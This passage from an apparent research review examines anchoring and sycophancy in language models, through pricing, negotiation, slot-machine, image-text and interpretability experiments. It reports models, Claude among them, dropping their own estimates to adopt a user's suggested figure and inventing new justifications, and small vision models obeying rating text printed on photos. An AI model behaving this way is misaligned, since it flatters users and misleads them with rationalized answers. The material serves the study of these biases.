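When the suggestion came first, Claude seemed to treat it as evidence. A suggestion of $78 raised its average price by $6.41, about 45% of the way to $78, while a suggestion of $1,000 raised it by only 48 cents. McKinsey's suggestions usually had more influence than an intern's. When challenged after answering, Claude mostly either adopted the suggested price or stayed within $2 of its first answer. The source then made little difference for moderate prices. At $78, 95% of answers matched an intern's suggestion and almost 100% matched McKinsey's. The source still mattered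 at $100, where 43% matched the intern's suggestion and 79% matched McKinsey's.

GPT-5.4 Mini was harder to sway. After one challenge, it adopted a suggestion of $70 in 32% of cases, but it never adopted $10, $160 or $1,000, even after five challenges. When the first prompt mentioned $58, the model's own median price, its average recommendation rose from about $57 to $60.50. Neither copying nor a pull towards the number can explain a rise past $58, so some of the reaction was a presence effect, perhaps a response to learning that someone had already proposed a price.

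Claude also rewrote its reasons to fit the new price. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a premium shirt. The user then mentioned that an intern had suggested $160, which added no facts about the shirt. Claude changed its recommendation to $160, reclassified the shirt as a luxury product and praised the profit margin.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute the larger effect of the second version to timing, but that version also questioned the model's answer. They did not test the question without a price, or a late price suggestion without the question, so either the timing or the pressure could be the cause. The T-shirt also has no single correct price. A user who repeats the same figure five times may be telling the adviser what they want, so adopting it could be a sensible reading of the request.

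### Does the model want to please the user?

If models adopt a user's claim in order to win approval, they should do so less when the user can't see the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this with two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models answered multiple-choice questions after a user had endorsed a wrong option. One prompt said that the user would see the answer, and the other said that only an independent grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both conditions, although a separate check showed that the models understood who would see their answers.

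The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better accuracy record. A wish for approval therefore can't be the main reason they adopted answers in this task, and a model that merely copied would have ignored the accuracy figures. A habit of agreement learned in training could still persist when there is nobody to please. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources much less often, even when they were right.

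### Opening offers in a negotiation

An opponent's number deserves more suspicion than a colleague's, because the opponent gains if the number has an effect. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from online classified advertisements. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic.

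They measured the buyer's result on a scale where 1 means paying its target price and 0 means paying the most they assumed it would accept. A high opening offer worsened the result for all four standard models, and the warning only partly helped. The researchers then tried two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, as buyers against the same sellers as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. The table shows how much worse each buyer did than in an ordinary negotiation.

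| Buyer | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer has a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Reasoning helped QwQ in both conditions, but it helped o1 only when the buyer had a warning. Extended reasoning alone is therefore not a dependable defence, at least in these older models.

The buyers were not simply copying the opening offer. In one apartment negotiation, the seller's opening price rose by $200, from $2,550 to $2,750, while the final price rose by $300, from $2,150 to $2,450. The instruction to open high may also have made the seller bargain harder afterwards, in which case the buyer's judgment explains only part of the increase in the final price.

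Newer models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation between opening offers and final prices of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper expresses both prices as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's maximum, and these limits varied from game to game. If every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 48, the two positions would still rise and fall together, because both depend on the same limits. Many sellers did open at 50, so some of the correlation may come from how it was calculated.

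*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) also looked at the agents' written reasoning. Agents negotiating a car sale often identified the other side's priorities correctly, but the final price followed the first price proposed and hardly reflected how much either side cared about price. This suggests that a model can have useful information that has little effect on the number it accepts. However, price made up only 17% of the buyer's overall benefit, so buyers had limited reason to bargain over it.

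Agents also don't hold on to every opening number equally. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in supply-chain negotiations that the buyer opened, payment terms stayed close to the first proposal while quantities moved more.

### Asking for evidence that can be checked

Researchers can test whether a model re-estimates or instead copies or obeys the number in its prompt. They can ask the model for its own number, together with evidence that someone else can check without knowing that number, such as the position of each error or an input that makes a program crash. They can then compare the evidence when the prompt contains a low number, a high number or none. If a high number makes the model search harder and re-estimate, the model should find more real errors. If the model copies or obeys the number, its total will rise but it won't find more real errors, and a low number may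 make it leave out errors it can find.

ErrorBench comes closest to running this test in full, and its results support the view that the GPT and Claude models copy or obey the number. The health research reviews described earlier provide a partial test, since the criticisms were hardly better in reviews with corrected scores. The pricing and negotiation experiments had no comparable evidence to check. No one appears to have run the test on prior scores, which would mean planting known faults in a text and seeing whether a low prior score helps a judge find more of them.

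A model's explanation is a poor substitute for such evidence, as Claude's new argument for the $160 T-shirt shows. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) includes a grading scheme that checks the reasoning and the final answer separately for movement towards a user's false claim, so it can detect when only the answer has shifted. But the scheme does not count a numerical answer as sycophantic if it is still closer to the truth than to the claim, so it would miss smaller shifts.

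Even the full test doesn't rule out some explanations. A model might believe a stated total of six but find only four errors. An honest answer would then be "six, of which I found four", but Yang's format didn't allow that because it required a list followed by its total. Invented errors are a fault either way, but they don't show what total the model would have estimated if it could have given the two figures separately.

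The test also can't distinguish copying from obeying or from agreeing with the user, since in all three cases the model would give a new total without better evidence. Separating them requires changing the prompt, for example by presenting the same number as a target, a note for the files or the user's guess. Liu varied the wording and Shapira and colleagues varied the audience, but no published study seems to have combined such changes with a check of the evidence. For judgments such as the quality of a story, people may not agree on a list of faults to check.

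## Whether a number with no bearing on the question still moves the answer

A slot machine's number carries no information about how old Gandhi was when he died, so any shift in the answer towards it is an error. Irrelevant numbers therefore distinguish the three views more clearly than informative ones do.

If numbers distort judgment, a random number should pull the answer towards it, as the loaded dice did with German lawyers. If models use numbers as evidence, a random number should have no effect, but the same number from a reliable source should have a clear one. If models copy the nearest number, they should copy it whether it is random or comes from a reliable source. If models treat numbers as orders, they should follow only numbers worded like orders, so the wording around the number should matter most.

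### A slot machine before factual questions

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, placed a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 64" before 50 factual questions. The prompt did not ask the model to compare the number with anything. They took the wording from Huang and colleagues, and the questions and anchors from a public collection of experiments on people. For the question about Gandhi's age at death, the low anchor was 64 and the high anchor was 79.

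They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, each in three versions. The base version was trained only to predict text, the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow requests, and the distilled version was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

The models did not write their answers. Each question came with nine candidate answers, and the researchers calculated how much probability the model gave each one, with and without the slot machine. They then measured how much probability had moved:

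total variation distance = ½ × the sum of the changes in probability, ignoring their signs

Suppose a model gives the candidate answers 64, 72 and 78 probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. After the slot machine stops on 64, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. They have changed by 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.30. The distance is half that sum, 0.15, meaning that 15% of the probability has moved to a different answer. The model's average estimate has fallen from 74.8 to 73.0.

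The distance doesn't show which way the probability moved. It would also be 0.15 if that much probability had moved from 72 to 78, away from the slot machine's number. Owusu and Feldman therefore checked how often the average estimate moved towards the number, which would happen about half the time if the changes were random.

| Model | Moved towards a low number | Moved towards a high number |
|---|---|---|
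| Llama, base | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen, base | 92% | 96% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 50% | 86% |
| Llama, distilled | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen, distilled | 74% | 90% |

Overall, 82.5% of the shifts were towards the slot machine's number. On more than 90% of questions, the base models gave lower estimates after a low number and higher estimates after a high one. This is good evidence that the number itself shifted their answers, because a general disturbance from an extra sentence would not move estimates in the direction of the number.

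The instruction-tuned Qwen is a less clear case. Its estimates moved towards low numbers no more often than chance, so its shifts after low numbers may be general instability. If the slot machine sentence tended to raise Qwen's estimates whatever the number, that would help explain why they moved towards high numbers much more often.

High numbers also moved more probability than low ones, and the difference was clear in four of the six models. Owusu and Feldman suggest that models are more sensitive to numbers that extend the range of answers upwards. However, they used anchors from human experiments, in which the high and low numbers were not always equally far from the truth. For example, Gandhi died at 78, so the low number was 14 years off and the high number was only one year off. A fairer test would place both numbers at the same distance from the model's own estimate.

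The fixed list of candidate answers also limits what the result shows. In the Gandhi example, 64 and 79 were both on the list, so a tendency to simply repeat a recent number would register as anchoring. The models also never wrote an answer, so a shift in probability may not have changed what they would have said. If the probability a model assigns to 78 falls from 0.60 to 0.50 but is still the highest, its most likely answer is still 78.

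### Certainty and accuracy

Owusu and Feldman also asked which models and questions were most vulnerable. They defined certainty as the highest probability a model gave to any candidate without the slot machine. A model that was more certain shifted less, with an increase of one standard deviation in certainty reducing the total variation distance by about 0.04.

Once the researchers accounted for certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference to how far the number moved the answer. The slot machine's number shifted the answer of a model that was confidently wrong about Gandhi's age about as little as that of a model that was confidently right. Both results held when the researchers repeated the analysis with 99 questions.

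The link between higher certainty and smaller shifts was stronger in the instruction-tuned and distilled models than in the base models. It still held within each base model, though only weakly in Qwen. The researchers pooled the two base models' certainty scores, which may have hidden the link because the scores were not comparable.

Owusu and Feldman compare the role of certainty to the resource-rational account of human anchoring, but simple arithmetic might explain much of that role. Suppose the slot machine's number doubles the weight of the matching candidate, and all nine probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If the model started with no preference, that candidate's probability rises from 0.11 to 0.20, a shift of 0.09. If the model was 90% sure of a different answer and divided the rest equally, the candidate's probability rises from 0.0125 to about 0.025, a shift of only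 0.01. The weight doubles in both cases, but the shift is smaller when the model is certain because the candidate starts with a lower probability.

The same arithmetic applies whether the number moves the answer because it is treated as a hint or because of a tendency to repeat it, so the role of certainty doesn't favour any of the three views. The evidence view still fails here because, if it were right, a number from a slot machine wouldn't move the answer.

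The lack of a link with accuracy also makes sense, because a model can compare a number only with the answer it would otherwise give, and it can't separately check whether that answer is true. Resistance to irrelevant numbers therefore doesn't show a developer that a model is accurate on the subject. A developer also can't measure certainty by asking the model, because Owusu and Feldman calculated it from probabilities over a fixed list of answers. The confidence scores that debating agents write down, for example, are often at the maximum even when the answer is wrong.

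### The same number from two sources

A test with one irrelevant number can show that a model makes an error. Repeating the test with the same number from a reliable source shows whether the model takes the source into account. Jhang names *AnchorBench*, a 2026 test by Borjigin and colleagues, as the closest precedent for this comparison. *AnchorBench* separates irrelevant anchors from plausible ones and varies how the anchor enters the prompt.

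Jhang's own experiment is particularly useful because it includes recent models. It uses 50 factual questions, 30 from Huang and colleagues' collection and 20 new ones. The anchors are too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and are described in the prompt as coming from either a random-number generator or a reliable reference. When the anchor is presented as random, the model must also say whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, and has no access to tools or the web.

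The table shows the anchoring indices with 95% intervals. It also shows how often each model answered correctly without an anchor, based on 20 answers to practice questions.

| Model | Answer already known | Index, random number | Index, reliable reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
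| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

Jhang's index uses logarithms, so it can be converted into a ratio between answers. Because the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, an index of 0.43 means that GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were typically about 42% higher after the high reference than after the low one. Claude Sonnet 5.5's index of 0.02 means that its answers were less than 2% higher after the high random number than after the low one.

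GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved as the evidence view predicts. They ignored a number that the prompt attributed to a random generator, but moved almost halfway towards the same number when it came from a reliable source. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a weaker version of this pattern at low reasoning effort and ignored both kinds of number at high effort. Its index of 0.03 for random numbers at high effort is distinguishable from zero, but too small to matter in practice.

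### When the model already knows the answer

The small indices may still reflect memorized answers more than resistance to anchoring, since a model can repeat a memorized answer after any number, as gpt-oss-120B did with known facts in Bose's experiment. Jhang planned for this problem and only described the anchoring results for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings, instead of testing them formally, because those models could already give too many of the practice answers.

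However, knowledge alone probably can't explain the results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. If GPT-6.1 Sol ignored every number when it knew the answer, only about 20% of its answers could move. Fully adopting the reference on all of those questions would give it an average index of about 0.2, but its actual index was 0.43. The same reasoning gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a maximum of about 0.3, compared with an actual index of 0.49. Both models must have followed the reference on some questions they could have answered without it, yet they did not follow random numbers on the same questions.

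This argument depends on a rough estimate of the models' knowledge, based on only twenty practice answers, and the main questions may have been harder. The argument also doesn't work for Gemini at high effort, which didn't use the reliable reference either and may have been able to answer without it.

Jhang made both reference values wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that knew the answer became less accurate when it moved its answer towards either one. The experiment shows that the models respond to how a prompt describes a source, but not that they give the source the right amount of weight.

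Another experiment in the same paper avoids the known-answer problem by asking questions that no stored fact can answer, though it uses labels instead of numbers. Jhang described 32 everyday decisions, such as whether to add an insurance option, and asked how likely one option was to be better for the person concerned. In some versions, Jhang marked one option as the current state of affairs or the default, and explained that this had been decided by chance. In others, an independent adviser who had looked at the person's circumstances recommended an option.

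Switching the random label or default from one option to the other changed the models' average judgment by less than 2 percentage points, whereas switching the adviser's recommendation changed it by 50 to 72 points. This held for all six configurations, although the estimates for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b were much less precise. Models can therefore disregard information that a prompt describes as random, even when they have no remembered answer to use instead. A label may be easier to disregard than a number, since a number can be copied into a numerical answer.

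### Why Qwen3's index of 0.95 is weak evidence

It is unclear whether random numbers moved Qwen3-8B's answers. Its index of 0.95 would mean that it adopted them almost completely, but the interval runs from −0.20 to 2.24, which includes zero. The same model had an index of −0.37 for the reliable reference. Taken literally, the two indices would mean that it follows random generators and moves away from trusted sources, so random variation is a more likely explanation.

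The variation is large because the model was often guessing and the two anchors are fairly close together. On Jhang's scale, the distance between the anchors is ln 2.25, or about 0.81. If a model's two guesses about a population happen to differ by a factor of ten, the difference is ln 10, or about 2.30, so that question has an index of 2.30 ÷ 0.81, or about 2.8. A few guesses like these can dominate the average of 50 questions. The intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are narrow because those models could recall most of the answers.

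Jhang asked the same questions twice, which confirmed that the guesses were unstable. GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the same number in 37 of 40 cases, Qwen3-8B in 23 and gpt-oss-120b in only 14. The index of 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b is therefore weak evidence of resistance to anchoring, and Qwen3's 0.95 is also weak evidence that it was anchored.

This makes anchoring hard to measure with factual questions. A model that knows the answers gives precise results that can't show much anchoring, while one that doesn't know them could show it but gives noisy results. Asking each question many times would reduce the noise, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did by having each text graded 100 times.

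### Five estimates instead of one

Jhang also tested whether a different answer format would reduce anchoring. The model gave five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for its estimated likelihood, and a program calculated the weighted average. Averaging might reduce the effect of any one estimate that stays close to the anchor. Research on people offers some support for this idea, because averaging several estimates by the same person can be more accurate than using one.

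For random numbers, the new format lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 and raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, because both intervals include zero (−1.99 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and −0.79 to 1.10 for gpt-oss-120b). GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed almost no anchoring before the change, and their indices hardly moved.

The format's clearest effect was to make the noisy models easier to measure. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b's index for random numbers was 0.20 (interval 0.03 to 0.42), which suggests a small pull that its single answers had been too erratic to reveal. Qwen3-8B's index for the reliable reference rose from −0.37 to 0.60 (interval 0.38 to 0.81), so the model does appear to follow a trusted source. Its index for random numbers is still too imprecise to show whether it follows those less.

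Five estimates in one reply are not independent, because the model can read its first estimate while it writes the second. An early estimate close to the anchor may therefore influence the rest. Jhang concludes that the format is not a general remedy for bias.

### Numbers printed on images

An irrelevant number can also enter a model's context as part of an image. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) printed "Rate this image as X/10" on each of 700 street photographs from 14 cities, with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Six small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then rated each picture's visual appeal from 0 to 10.

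All six models gave ratings that varied with the number printed on the photograph. The number accounted for 18% of the variation in ratings in Gemma-4-E4B and 77% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Its effect was 2.5 times as large as that of severely degrading the image, so the ratings can't have changed mainly because the printed text covers part of the photograph.

When the prompt asked only for a score and the text contained 2, 4, 6 or 8, Qwen3-VL-8B gave every photograph exactly that rating, however attractive the street. Its average rating was 3.99 points lower with a printed 0 than without any text, and 3.37 points higher with a printed 8, which gives an anchoring index of (3.37 + 3.99) ÷ 8, or 0.92. MiniCPM-V-4's average moved by −1.93 and +1.04 points, an index of 0.37, almost the same as in the original wheel of fortune experiment.

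The number has no bearing on the picture's appeal, but "Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction, so a model that answers 8 may be obeying it rather than anchoring on the number. Shalankin tried three other wordings on three of the models, which helps to distinguish the two.

"Score: 8/10" generally had the largest effect. One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, gave every photograph an 8 when it saw this label. "Another person rated this 8/10" usually had the smallest effect. Under the evidence view, it should have had the largest, since it is the only wording that mentions someone who has looked at the photograph. These small models seem to have responded more to text that looked like the answer they had to produce. Liu's small models similarly copied a wrong number far more often after "the answer is" than after "Note:".

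The last wording, just "8/10", had no detectable effect on Gemma-4-E4B but still affected the other two models. A bare "8/10" looks like a rating when the task is to rate something out of ten, so the experiment does not show that any number in a photograph would change the result. The number on a bus or a price in a shop window would be a better equivalent of the slot machine.

### Why experiments disagree

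Studies of irrelevant numbers have produced very different results. Huang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested anchored at least as much as people do, although a number from a slot machine had less influence than anchors related to the question. Jhang found almost no effect of random numbers in three recent models. The results may differ partly because the models differ and partly because researchers designed their tests differently.

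Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated how much such choices can matter by running an anchoring test in every combination of the following:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | 3: a human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Anchor distance | 3: high, medium or low |
| Delivery of the anchor | 3: comparative, embedded or incidental |
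| Question | 5 |
| Treatment of outliers | 2: kept or removed |

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could defend. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Someone who reported only part of this range could conclude that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away from the anchor. Vaccaro adds that a researcher could pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present this as proof that the finding is robust.

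The extremes of the range probably exaggerate the problem. Half of the versions differ from the other half only in how they treat outliers, and each version covers a single question. With more than a thousand noisy results, the highest and lowest would be far apart even if every model had the same underlying tendency. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

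The range also doesn't show how much each choice contributed, but other experiments suggest why some of them matter. The choice of model matters because, in Shalankin's results, some models copy a number that others nearly ignore. How the number is presented matters because the same number can look like an answer, an opinion or a stray detail. A number also has less effect on people when they aren't asked to compare it with anything.

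A distant anchor may be too implausible to follow. For example, a suggested T-shirt price of $78 influenced Claude Haiku 4.5 far more than one of $1,000. The distance between anchors also affects how the index scales chance differences. If two answers differ by 5 by chance, the index is 0.5 when the anchors are 10 apart, but only 0.05 when they are 100 apart. Tests with close anchors will therefore produce more extreme indices in both directions, even if distance has no effect on the model.

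Jhang's results for Qwen3-8B show how a conclusion can depend on the answer format. With single answers, the model's index was 1.32 higher for random numbers than for reliable references. With five estimates, it was 0.26 lower. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but a paper that reported only single answers could have described the model as unable to recognise a good source, and one that reported only five estimates could have described it as moderately good at doing so.

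Vaccaro proposes that researchers preregister their prompts and models as well as their hypotheses and analysis. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. It may matter more for language models, because running another version of an experiment takes seconds and costs almost nothing, while another round of human participants takes weeks and requires funding. Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since a prompt chosen after 15 trial versions may have been chosen because it produced the expected result.

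Jhang preregistered the anchoring experiment. The plan allowed formal tests of whether random numbers pull answers toward them in only two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and neither test found that they did. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5 makes an index much above 0.1 unlikely on these questions, but the interval for gpt-oss-120b is too wide to rule out much.

### Recent models and small ones

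GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely change their answers to a factual question when it includes a number that the prompt attributes to a random generator. Random sentencing demands influenced the German judges and lawyers more. The models' results are evidence against the idea that any number in the context automatically shifts a model's answer.

Small models are more vulnerable to irrelevant numbers. Most of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that Owusu and Feldman tested shifted probability towards a slot machine's number, and the Qwen3-VL-8B model that Shalankin tested copied numbers from images regardless of what else the images showed. Developers still use models of this size as cheap classifiers and judges, so this vulnerability matters in practice.

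Size may not explain the difference, because the recent models also know more facts and were trained differently, and no experiment varies these factors separately. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, but Jhang cites a study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models still anchored. The prior-score experiment doesn't support a simple rule about size either.

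The evidence on recent models covers only an easy case, in which the prompt identifies the number as random. Bose points out that training data contain detailed descriptions of classic psychology experiments, so a recent model might recognise the set-up from such a prompt and know that it should ignore the number. An agent's context has no such labels, so the model has to work out that a ticket number or a score for a different document is irrelevant. Jhang's experiment did not test whether recent models can do this, because it had no condition with an unexplained number.

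## Where the pull arises in a model and what reduces it

Researchers who have a model's weights can inspect and change the values it computes between receiving a number and producing an answer. The evidence so far suggests that the number's influence spreads over many connections, and that further training changes which ones matter most, so switching off one small part of the model may not remove it. Most attempts to reduce anchoring change the prompt instead, and few succeed consistently.

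### Swapping values between two runs

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention carries information from one token's list to another's, which is how a number early in the prompt can affect an answer at the end. A feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. The values a component computes for a given prompt are its activations.

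Activation patching tests which activations matter for an answer. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a prompt, one with the anchor and one without, and saves the activations from the second. They then repeat the run with the anchor, replacing one activation with its saved value. If the answer moves towards the unanchored one, that activation carried some of the anchor's influence.

Suppose a model gives Gandhi's correct age at death a probability of 0.8, but only 0.5 when the prompt includes a number from a slot machine. If replacing one activation in the second run with its value from the first raises the probability to 0.7, that activation accounts for two-thirds of the drop. Repeating the swap for every token and layer shows where the number had its effect.

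### The SynAnchors study

Huang and colleagues used a variant of this method on questions from SynAnchors, a dataset they built because models may remember the answers to well-known anchoring questions. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and people selected them and checked the answers. In 60 of the 100 questions, the model makes a comparison before giving its own estimate. For example, it is asked whether avocado farming uses more or less than 3.65 billion cubic metres of water a year (10.85 billion in the high version). The true figure is 6.9 billion. The other 40 questions follow an unrelated number, such as 939 socks in a drawer before a question about the number of trees in the Amazon.

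The models answered each question 100 times under each condition. Huang and colleagues counted a comparison question as anchored if the anchoring index was above 0.4 and the difference between answers given high and low anchors was unlikely to be due to chance. Each unrelated-number question had only one anchor, so they compared answers with and without it. They counted the question if the answers differed by more than 20% on average and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. This second measure ignores the direction of the change, so it can show that the number's presence affected the answers, but not that they moved towards the number.

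| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

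For the patching experiment, Huang and colleagues chose ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had already shown anchoring. Their clean run used the full prompt, including the anchor. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens for the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. They then restored the clean activations one at a time:

restored effect = distance between clean and corrupted − distance between clean and restored

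The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" clearly affected the answer, but only before the middle layers, and not much more than the subject of the question did. The model's own first reply, "higher" or "lower", had little effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens early in processing.

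That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Attention moves information from the anchor's tokens to later ones, so activations at the anchor's position can stop mattering while the anchor still influences the answer through those later tokens. Adding noise also destroys the anchor instead of replacing it with a different value. The experiment shows that the model used the anchor's tokens, but not that they pulled the answer towards the anchor. The result doesn't favour any of the three views either, because a model has to read a number before it can copy it, weigh it as evidence or be misled by it.

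### Following the number along connections

A second study looked at the connections between components. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the result of each swap instead of carrying it out. It needs the change in each activation between the two runs, and the gradient, which is how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in that activation:

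estimated effect = change in activation × effect on the outcome per unit of change

If an activation rises by 0.4, and each unit of increase lowers the correct answer's lead by 1.5, the estimated effect on that lead is −0.6. This estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, which may not hold for large changes. The most accurate version of the method averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

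The researchers gave 100 factual questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Every question had nine lettered options, including the correct answer and both anchors. One prompt contained a slot machine's number, and the control replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so any difference in results came from the number.

This control may explain a puzzling result from Owusu and Feldman's earlier experiment, which compared prompts with and without the whole slot machine sentence. In that experiment, the instruction-tuned Qwen moved towards low numbers on only half of the questions. With the new control it did so on 75 of 100, so the sentence itself may have disturbed its earlier answers. However, the questions and the answer format also changed, and the format affects the results. When this model had only two options to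 choose from, its estimates moved in the expected direction after both the low and the high number on just 2% of questions, compared with 66% when it had nine options.

The outcome measure for the patching was the correct option's lead over the anchor's option in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The number reduced this lead in all four models. In the base Qwen, a low number reduced it by 1.28 on average, which cuts the odds of the correct option against the anchor's option to about 28% of their previous value.

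To check their estimates, Owusu and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked connections at their control values and gave everything else its value from the anchored run. They then calculated how much of the lost lead returned:

share recovered = (lead with the chosen connections kept − anchored lead) ÷ (control lead − anchored lead)

If the lead is 2.0 in the control run, 0.5 in the anchored run and 1.7 with the chosen connections kept, the share recovered is 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8. The researchers repeated this for sets of different sizes and summarised the results in a score that would be 1 if even the smallest sets recovered everything. Connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 with the best method, while whole components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. The number's influence is therefore easier to describe as a set of connections than as a fault in a few components.

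High and low numbers affected the models through many of the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections for one were also in the top 5% for the other, whereas two random selections would share about 5%. Keeping the connections identified with one kind of number recovered 72% to 99% of the lead lost to the other kind, depending on the model. One remedy might therefore work for numbers that are too high or too low.

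Base and instruction-tuned versions also shared about two-thirds of their top connections, but these transferred less reliably between versions. When the base Qwen was tested with a low number, its own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of its lost lead, while the instruction-tuned version's top 5% recovered 29%. Transfer was usually better for high numbers and for larger sets of connections. Some of the variation is probably noise. In a test with low numbers, the instruction-tuned Llama recovered 41% with the connections identified for low numbers but 81% with those identified for high numbers.

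The important connections began mostly in the earlier layers in Llama, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment on the same model, but mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Anchoring is therefore not shallow in every model, and a developer would have to retest a fix on each new model and after further training of the same model. Owusu and colleagues did not try to disable the connections, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce anchoring without harming the model's other abilities.

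These results don't show which of the three views is right, because the model would favor the anchor's option whether it treated the number as a hint or just repeated it. Rerunning the experiment with Jhang's two sources, a random generator and a reliable reference, would be more informative, because the number's effect along these routes should differ between the two only if the model weighs the source.

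### Which part of the prompt changes the probabilities?

Valencia-Clavijo's *Anchors in the Machine* uses a simpler method, which removes parts of the prompt and leaves the model's internal values unchanged. Each prompt had four fields: an opening scene such as a roulette wheel, the number, a question comparing the number with the true value, and a request for an estimate. Keeping or removing each field gives 16 versions. The number's contribution to a possible answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the number is added, taken over the eight combinations of the other three fields. Game theorists call this average a Banzhaf value.

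Six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, assigned probabilities to every answer from 0% to 100%. Their expected answers were usually higher with a high anchor than with a low one. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical difference was about 7 percentage points, an anchoring index of 0.13.

The number's measured contribution often didn't match this shift. In GPT-Neo-125M, expected answers usually rose after the high number, while the number's average contribution fell. The way Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contributions could explain this. If adding a number doubled the probability of all 101 answers, its contribution to each would be large, but the expected answer would not move because their relative probabilities would stay the same. The average contribution therefore measures the number's overall effect on the probabilities of these answers, not how far it pulls the estimate.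 Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about internal mechanisms, and the result doesn't favour any of the three views.

### Early remedies on GPT-4

Developers who use a commercial model usually can't change its internal values, but they can change its instructions. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested several instructions on questions from a forecasting game, such as the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on Sunday. For that question, the prompt gave a relevant fact (the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F) and then one player's prediction (60°F or 76°F). GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times.

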